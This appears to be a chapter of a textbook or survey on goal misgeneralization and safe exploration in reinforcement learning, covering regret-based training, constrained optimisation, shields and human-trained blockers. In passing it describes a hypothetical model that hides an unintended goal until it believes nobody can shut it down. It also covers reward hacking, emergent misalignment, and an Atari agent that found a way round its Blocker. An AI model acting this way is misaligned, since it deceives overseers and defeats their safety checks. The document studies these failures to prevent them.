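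The researchers also examined what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. The algorithm, PPO, trains a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times. Each time, it went through and kept moving right, away from the spot that the critic valued most. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different goals, both of them wrong, even though the reward was correct.

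In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using each one to open one chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a good strategy was to collect every key and open chests along the way. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

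The cause of goal misgeneralization is similar to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where a cleaner's choice of route fitted many different rewards. But goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training data contain evidence that distinguishes the possible goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields, but situations where this difference mattered were too rare. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

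### Levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how rare situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy can be before training fails. Its main example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. A *level* θ is one maze, with fixed positions for the walls, the cheese and the mouse's start. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the true goal.

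A level separates the true goal from the proxy goal by C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "distinguishing". For example, if the cheese is within reach but not in the corner, a mouse can run to the corner, stay there and get no true reward. A level does not separate the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. This happens when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, or when walls cut the cheese off completely, because every policy then has a true return of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels be distinguishing, and they focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

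Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that, when deployed, is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC of true return.

The proof uses the example of a mouse that always runs to the corner. Suppose 1 percent of the training mazes are separating. The mouse loses at most 1 point in each of these and acts optimally in the rest, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best. Training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best can therefore accept this one. Suppose that after training the cheese is always 20 steps away and never in the corner. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, reaching the cheese is worth 0.98 points, and the mouse loses all of that by running to the corner.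 The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. How likely this is depends on which goals the algorithm learns more easily, which the theorem does not cover.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises worst-case regret, where an adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ after seeing the policy:

min over π of max over Λ of { average over θ in Λ of [max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)] }

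Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α and β are. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could take the shortest path to the cheese in every maze. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary puts all the probability on mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, and the regret is 0.98, even though such mazes were rare in the original training distribution.

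This guarantee is strong because its condition is demanding. A mouse whose average return is within 0.02 of the best can still fail completely in 1 maze out of 50, whereas a worst-case regret below 0.02 requires it to be almost perfect in every maze. The theorem also covers failures from incompetence, since it bounds lost return from any cause. The guarantee is useful only if an algorithm can find such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee by the difference between the highest regret and the regret of its choice, so an adversary that misses a maze with a regret of 0.98 leaves almost nothing guaranteed.

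The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the best possible policy has a worst-case regret of 0.3 there. The mouse can then minimise its worst-case regret and still have a regret of up to 0.3 in mazes where the cheese is in plain view. A refined criterion that, after minimising the worst case, also reduces regret in the remaining mazes can address this.

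Worst-case value would be a poor substitute for regret. In further experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that looked for mazes with low returns. For most training distributions, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the mazes it collected, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary mazes that had the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to do well in any mazes. Regret is zero when the cheese is unreachable, as it was during the power cut in the earlier example, so a regret adversary discards these mazes.

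### Searching for high regret

*Domain randomisation* is the standard way to train for average return across many levels. In each round, a program generates new levels from a fixed distribution and the agent trains on them. Separating levels therefore make up a share α of its experience.

*Prioritised level replay* adds a memory of levels, which held 4,096 in these experiments. In some rounds, the program generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them. In others, it trains the agent on levels from the memory and updates their regret estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. If 256 mazes run in parallel and one in every thousand is a separating maze, a separating maze appears about once in four rounds of new levels. Randomisation would train on that maze once, but replay can return to it for as long as the mouse does badly there.

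*ACCEL* also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained on. In the main experiments, each copy received 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. No edit moved the cheese, so ACCEL could not turn an ordinary maze into a separating one. Once it had found a rare separating maze, however, it could fill the memory with variants of it. Replay and ACCEL are both forms of *unsupervised environment design*, in which an adversary adapts the training levels to the agent.

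Both methods need to estimate regret, which depends on the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an exact version, which finds the shortest path in the cheese mazes and compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items in Keys and Chests.

The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. Separating levels, in which the true goal and the proxy goal call for different behavior, made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels and nearly all of the test levels. In the second kind of maze, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish, which holds the cheese in ordinary levels. In the third, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

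| Environment | Separating share that randomisation needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every method held at 1%, some lower |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Held at lower shares than randomisation |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than randomisation |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable method. In all three environments, it avoided goal misgeneralization at every nonzero share of separating levels tested (levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior), down to 1 in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goals in separating levels, so incompetence alone does not explain their failures.

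Estimated regret fails when the agent has never done well in a level. If the highest return so far and the current return are both 0, the estimate is 0, so the agent appears to have nothing left to learn there. This is a serious problem in Keys and Chests, because chests are scarce in the separating levels and the agent is unlikely to open many by luck. ACCEL then fills its memory with variants of the levels that have the highest estimated regret. Exact regret avoids this problem, but the researchers could compute it only because they wrote a program that already solves the task. Designers who had such a program for an office robot would have little need to train the robot by trial and error.

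The percentages in the table also depend on choices the researchers made. In Cheese on a Dish, they showed the mouse the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they showed each position once, all the methods, including randomisation, were fairly robust even at small shares of separating levels. Longer training also helped randomisation. With 1 separating level in 1,000, it gradually stopped failing when they trained it for more than the usual 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, even after 1,500 million steps, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Regret-based runs of 200 million steps took about twice as long on the same hardware, so the extra computing time does not explain their advantage in that environment.

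The researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Even some of the better agents failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

### What the simulator has to contain

The second theorem's guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce. Designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels separate it from the true goal, but they must be able to train the agent on those levels once the adversary finds them. When no training maze separated the two goals and ACCEL's edits didn't move the cheese, the method had no such mazes to amplify. When edits could move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the training distribution contained no separating mazes.

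That success depended on someone treating the cheese's position as something that could vary. A maze has few such features, and they are easy to list, but Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic, although she would now prefer video calls. To prevent this with regret-based training, the designers would have needed a simulator that could produce a pandemic. An adversary restricted to the world as they imagined it in 2019 would never find one. The robust planners that gave a flooded office zero probability had the same limitation.

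Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that simulators and learned models of environments already cover a very wide range of situations, and that more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries. Better search would help find levels that are possible but rare, such as 1 in 100,000, but not features that the simulator cannot represent. For those, they suggest other approaches, including agents that ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

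The most difficult case for this assumption is a hypothetical one from Shah and colleagues, in which a very capable model pursues an unintended goal and knows that people will shut it down if it behaves badly. The model would behave perfectly throughout training. It would reveal its goal only when it believed that nobody could stop it, so a simulator would have to convince it of that. Adding a wider variety of ordinary situations would do little to expose it.

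### Whether the reward is right in unusual levels

Regret-based training also requires a reward that is correct in the separating levels. In the mazes, a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese, and it works equally well wherever the cheese is. Learned rewards are less dependable on unfamiliar inputs, and separating levels are rare in training.

A regret adversary could make a robot more likely to exploit an error in the reward. The earlier reward model scored a flood of polish 0.1 higher than the best ordinary floor, so a robot that cleans properly has that much apparent regret in any room with enough polish to flood it. If polish is rare, a robot trained by randomisation may never learn to exploit the error. But once the regret estimate accounts for the score from flooding, an adversary would keep selecting rooms with polish until the robot learned to flood them.

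Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. That would mean using the methods of the previous section, which require a suitable set of candidate rewards. Designers who choose regret-based training therefore need to check the reward more carefully in rare situations than in common ones, because the agent will spend much of its training in the rare ones.

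### Which unintended goal an agent learns

Several wrong goals may fit the same training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape. The reward was correct in training, but the agent could not have learned from it which feature to prefer.

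Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes it had never seen, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

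The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a single score to each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with their line and gem. Results from one network and one set of pictures may therefore not carry over to another.

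Agents also still valued features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, including for kinds of history it was not fitted to. They did not test regret-based training, but their results address which goal an agent learns when several would earn nearly the same reward, a question the first theorem leaves open.

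### Language models

Unintended goals can also appear in language models without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer. The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking something before answering.

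It can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct when a model is trained on human judgements. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to give informative answers to everything, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

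*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which trains a language model on questions whose correct answer is always option A. The reward is correct for every training question, but the model learns to choose by position, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. This habit also appeared on data outside the training set. The paper's title uses the term "reward hacking", but by this section's definitions this is goal misgeneralization, because choosing A is a mistake only once the correct answer is no longer always A.

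Researchers also compare goal misgeneralization with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the two as forms of unintended generalization. In many emergent misalignment experiments, however, the narrow data consist of harmful advice or examples of reward hacking, so the training signal itself favours bad behaviour. The comparison is closer when the data are harmless, and the same paper cites earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

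Regret-based training would be difficult to transfer to language models. Prompts would take the place of levels, and another model could write unusual ones. But to calculate regret, developers would need to know the score of the best possible answer to each prompt. In a maze, a program can calculate the best possible score by finding the shortest path to the cheese, but nobody has an equivalent method for most of what people ask a chatbot.

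## Definitions and methods of safe exploration

Designers who let a robot learn in a real office have to decide how much harm to accept while it learns. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return while ensuring reasonable performance, or respecting safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A limit on harm in one phase does not cover the other, so a robot that finishes training without an accident can still have one after it is deployed.

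### Four meanings of "safe"

Suppose the robot trains for 1,000 days in an office with vases. The designers could limit its *expected cost* to an average of 0.1 broken vases a day. They could limit the *probability of a violation* to a 1 percent chance of any breakage each day. They could require that the robot can always *return* to its charging dock with probability at least 0.95. Or they could limit the *total* over all of training to 10 broken vases. The table shows which behaviours meet each requirement if the limits on expected cost and probability apply to each day separately.

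| Behaviour | Expected cost | Probability | Return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short cut daily and breaks a vase on 5% of days | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Squeezes daily past a cabinet of 100 vases, which falls once in 200 days | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rolls down a step into the basement on day 1 and can't climb back | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breaks one vase on each of the first five days and none afterwards | No | No | Yes | Yes |

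The robot that got stuck in the basement broke nothing, so only the requirement that it be able to get back rules out its behavior. The designers could penalize getting stuck, but then they would have to know beforehand where that can happen, or the robot would have to find out by getting stuck.

The protection that a limit on probability provides depends heavily on the period it covers. If each day carries an independent 1 percent chance of breakage, the chance of getting through 1,000 days without any is about 1 in 23,000. Many proofs therefore cover all of training and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never violates the constraint.

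*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the total safety violation during training. Its learner may exceed the safety limit by a bounded amount per episode during an initial estimation phase. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs after that phase is safe, so the total violation hardly grows with longer training.

### Being able to get back

Many exploration algorithms are proven to eventually learn to do well. The proofs tend to assume *ergodicity*, which means that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. A helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot return to its starting state after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

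Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition supposes that somebody recalls the robot at an unpredictable moment. A policy is safe at level 0.95 if some single return policy would then bring the robot home with probability at least 0.95, averaged over everything the robot is unsure about. They chose this definition after finding counterexamples to three simpler ones, and each counterexample can be reproduced in the office.

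Whether a place is safe can depend on how often the robot uses it, so a list of safe places is not enough. If each trip over a worn ramp has a 2 percent chance of trapping the robot, the robot has about an 80 percent chance of still being free after 11 trips and a 36 percent chance after 50.

A way back is also not enough if the robot cannot reliably find it. Suppose the robot drops into a room with two doors, one leading home and the other into a lift shaft, and cannot tell them apart. A way home exists, but the robot will find it only half the time.

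A robot cannot judge safety from the average of its models. Suppose a door is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get out. In reality, the robot has a 50 percent chance of being shut in for good.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they substitute a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. The program plans with the average model but pays a penalty at each uncertain step, equal to the expected amount by which the true transition probabilities fall short of their averages. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt. The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

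v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v

which gives v = 0. The true chance is 0.5 and the average model gives 1, so the estimate errs on the side of caution, in this case by a lot. The program uses such estimates to find the best return policy, and then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the estimated chance of return above the required level.

### Two buttons

No algorithm can explore safely without some prior knowledge. Suppose the robot faces two identical buttons. One starts the dishwasher, the other sets off the sprinklers and ruins the office, and the robot must press one of them. If it presses the left button with probability p, and the sprinklers are equally likely to be on either side, it ruins the office with probability

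0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Better learning doesn't help, because nothing the robot can observe before it presses distinguishes the buttons. If it has to make ten such choices, it gets through all of them about once in 1,000 attempts.

A huge penalty for ruining the office would not help either. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, point out that a *model-free* agent, which learns the value of actions without learning a model of the world, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise say that an agent cannot visit only safe states without prior knowledge of what is safe. The robot could stay safe by never pressing anything, if that were allowed, but then it would not wash any dishes.

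Several kinds of knowledge change the odds, and each leaves something open.

| Knowledge | How it helps with the buttons | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe region | The robot knows of a third button that does no harm | Which of the other two is safe |
| Smoothness | Neighbouring buttons do similar things, so a harmless press is evidence about the next button | Whether danger can begin suddenly |
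| Demonstrations | The staff press the left button every day | What the buttons they never press do |
| A simulator | The robot can press both buttons there first | Whether the real buttons have the same wiring |
| A person to ask | One question may settle the matter | Whether the person knows, and answers in time |

In García and Fernández's survey, the teachers who give advice during training can be people or simple controllers, and need not be experts at the task. The survey also reports that the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition began with neural networks that imitated error-free teachers, which indirectly reduced crashes.

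### Putting a limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision problem with a separate cost C and a limit d on its expected discounted sum:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

If the transition probabilities are known and there are finitely many states, linear programming can find the best policy. Otherwise, a common approach is to turn the limit into a price λ, using the *Lagrangian*

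L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

A *primal-dual* algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy for a while, changes it to increase J − λJ_C, and then raises λ if the cost was above the limit or lowers λ if the cost was below it.

In the earlier example of two routes to the kitchen, the short cut earns 10 points and the hall earns 3. The agent now loses no points for a fallen vase, but it must average at most 0.02 fallen vases per trip. A vase falls on 5 percent of trips by the short cut, so the best policy takes the short cut on 40 percent of trips and earns 5.8 points on average. The matching penalty is 140 points per vase, because both routes are then worth 3 points on average.

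The algorithm has to find this penalty, λ, by trial and error. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises by 3 after each batch of 100 trips in which the robot exceeds the limit. The robot then takes the short cut on every trip for 47 batches and breaks about 235 vases, when the limit allowed 94. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, accept that primal-dual methods can converge to policies that satisfy the constraint, but want every policy during training to satisfy it too.

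Their algorithm starts with a policy π_k that is within the limit. It runs that policy and estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much more return the action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. It estimates an advantage for cost, A_C, in the same way. The next policy solves

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ κ

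In these averages, the actions come from the new policy π but the states come from the old policy, because the robot has data only on states it has visited. The limit κ on the divergence keeps the two policies close, so the old states remain reasonably representative of those the new policy would visit.

The new policy will still visit somewhat different states, and its true cost can overshoot the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the overshoot is at most

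√(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this is about 2.5. With γ = 0.99 it is 280, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. The formula then guarantees nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never breaks the limit, but it takes steps too small to be practical. In their experiments on simulated walking robots, the practical version trained policies with thousands of parameters and succeeded in enforcing the constraints. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the same update.

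*Barrier* methods keep the learner away from the limit. A typical one adds a multiple of log(d − J_C(π)) to the return. Each halving of the remaining margin, d − J_C(π), lowers this objective by the same amount, so the penalty grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines a barrier with steps small enough that no update uses more than half of the margin the learner can be confident it has. With probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every policy it tries stays within its constraints. For 95 percent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00005.

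Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that separating cost from reward prevents an agent from earning reward through harmful behaviour, which they equate with reward hacking. However, this works only for harm that the cost function measures.

### Widening a region known to be safe

Confidence-bound methods start from a few choices known to be safe and add others once the data give enough confidence that they are safe too. *SafeOpt* (Sui et al., 2015) does this for settings an engineer can change freely. Engineers have used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers.

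*SafeMDP*, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, accounts for the fact that a mobile robot has to travel through the places between its current position and its destination. It models safety with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every place, with smaller margins near places the robot has measured. It also assumes that safety changes by at most L per metre.

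Suppose safety is measured by the floor's grip, the robot needs a grip of at least 0.3, and L is 0.1 per metre. At its dock, the robot measures 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.1, so the grip there is at least 0.5. The grip cannot fall below 0.3 within 2 metres, so the robot can add that stretch to its safe set. At the edge of the stretch, it measures 0.45 with a margin of 0.05, which adds another metre. If it measures 0.36 with a margin of 0.03 at the new edge, it can add only 30 centimetres more.

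The algorithm repeats four steps. It uses its measurements and the assumption of smoothness to find every place it can certify as safe. It discards any that the robot cannot both reach and return from by a safe path. It sends the robot to the remaining place where the model is most uncertain, considering only places where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set. It then updates the model with the new measurement. The algorithm stops when no useful measurement would reduce the model's uncertainty much.

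Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, to a chosen accuracy. If a patch of safe floor lies beyond a strip of ice, the robot will never reach it, but no other algorithm following the same rules could either. The proof also assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe.

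The SafeMDP algorithm was tested on a map of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was set at 25. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could not leave once inside. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area. A version that went wherever uncertainty was highest, regardless of whether the measurement would enlarge the safe set, was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. A version that checked slopes but not whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Random exploration and a version with no slope limit both attempted unsafe actions.

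Turchetta and colleagues did not run the experiment with the settings that the proof requires. For a failure probability of 5 percent, the formula in the proof would make the margin of error almost 500 standard deviations wide by the end of the run, even on generous assumptions. With margins that wide, the rover would stay at its landing site. They instead used a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations and tuned the model's other settings to the terrain.

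### Blocking actions with a model

A *shield* sits between the learner and its environment and replaces any action that could break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the cleaning robot's wet mop never touches a live socket". They also supply an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action.

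A program then computes the shield before training begins. In outline, it first marks the states that break a rule. It then marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. For example, if the robot needs two metres to stop from full speed, a state one metre from a socket at full speed also gets marked, so the shield has to slow the robot earlier. During training, the learner proposes an action, and the shield either passes it on or substitutes one that cannot lead to a marked state.

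The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so engineers can replace the learning algorithm and keep the shield. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. This is to be expected where unsafe actions also waste time, but it isn't guaranteed. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that similar filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, because the learner may never collect the data it needs to find a good policy.

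The main drawback of shielding, which the shielding paper acknowledges, is that someone must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the two-button example, the engineers would have to program the shield with which button sets off the sprinklers.

### Blocking actions by hand

When nobody can write such a model, a person can watch the agent and stop it. Saunders and colleagues tried this with three Atari games and chose an outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

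A person watched a slowed-down game frame by frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to block actions even when the predicted risk was low, since missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a safe action. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

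Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but only on the second attempt.

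The first Road Runner Blocker failed because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Deaths then rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had in effect over-optimised against the Blocker, as a policy can against a reward model. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

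Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If the person had overseen such an agent from the beginning, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

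A safer agent therefore makes the Blocker harder to train. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes at the start, while a person is there to block them, and calling the person back only when the agent nears something unfamiliar. Their experiments also included only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. A person watching a car can brake for a pedestrian, but may be unable to undo a wrong decision made a minute earlier.

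Later methods learn more from each human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the learner benefits even if the correction was poor, and another that stores the corrections as training data for a robot. Most such systems still need an operator to watch, decide when to take over and choose what to do. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to do these jobs, with a person as a backstop.

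### Harm during training and harm afterwards

*Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, became a standard benchmark for constrained learning. Its tasks give a reward, such as for reaching a goal, and a separate cost for contact with hazards. Researchers can therefore report how much harm a learner did during training as well as how good its final policy was. Recent work with learned models of the environment uses harm during training as its main test.

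*ActSafe* applies the idea of a growing safe set to policies. The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data and, as in robust planning, assumes the worst of them, but only for the cost. It counts a policy as safe only if its expected cost under that worst model is within the limit. It first chooses safe policies that lead to the states it has learned least about, and later those with the highest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode if the learner starts with at least one safe policy and the environment is smooth enough.

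ActSafe incurred no cost during its ten training episodes in two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that did not plan for the worst case reached a higher reward but incurred costs. In Safety Gym tasks where the robot had only camera images, ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than constrained policy optimisation and other methods.

Those results leave out a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the robot collected data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers argue that a robot could do the warm-up under supervision, and that it made up less than 5 percent of the data. A designer who limits total harm over training would have to count any harm done during the warm-up. The warm-up replaces the safe starting policy that the theory assumes, since a network with random weights cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

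Wendl and colleagues start instead with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a more adventurous policy act as long as the cautious one could still take over in time to keep within a safety limit. Suppose a robot is allowed 5 bumps per trip. Before each action, SOOPER adds the bumps so far to a pessimistic estimate of how many more there would be if the robot took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the robot has had 3 bumps, it goes ahead when the estimate is 1.5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 2.5.

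The adventurous policy trains inside a learned model of the environment. In the model, any such takeover ends the episode, and the policy receives only the return that the cautious policy could be relied on to earn from there. It therefore learns to do better than the cautious policy without triggering takeovers. A bonus for visiting uncertain states improves the model, so takeovers become rarer. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER respects the limit throughout and that its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof for ActSafe covers only the final policy's performance, so ActSafe's return while exploring could be very poor.

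SOOPER was compared with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks, in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It was the only method whose largest cost during training stayed within the limit on all five. On each task, its reward improved at least as much as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. The costs were generally averages over 128 runs, which is the right test of a limit on expected cost but could hide individual runs that went well over it.

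Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from. Five repetitions on one track are limited evidence, but the car had to learn with real delays and noise.

Preventing catastrophes during training does not make the learned policy safe to use alone. In Pong, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, but the trained agent still attempted about 12 per 1,000 episodes. Saunders and colleagues found that the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophic actions were as it learned other things. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. When they stopped the learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, the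 attempts fell to zero. SOOPER's results are also for the adventurous and cautious policies working together, so they are not evidence that the adventurous policy would be safe alone.

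## Exploring safely when the model or the constraint is wrong

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid a route it knows little about, while an exploration rule such as R-max makes it try that route first. A robot that must explore without doing much harm needs some of both.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps cost separate from reward, so a robot can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Suppose the robot may knock over at most 0.02 vases per trip on average and can choose among three routes. The hall and the copy room have no vases.

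| Route | Estimated reward | Highest plausible reward | Estimated falls per trip | Highest plausible falls per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy room | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Short cut | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

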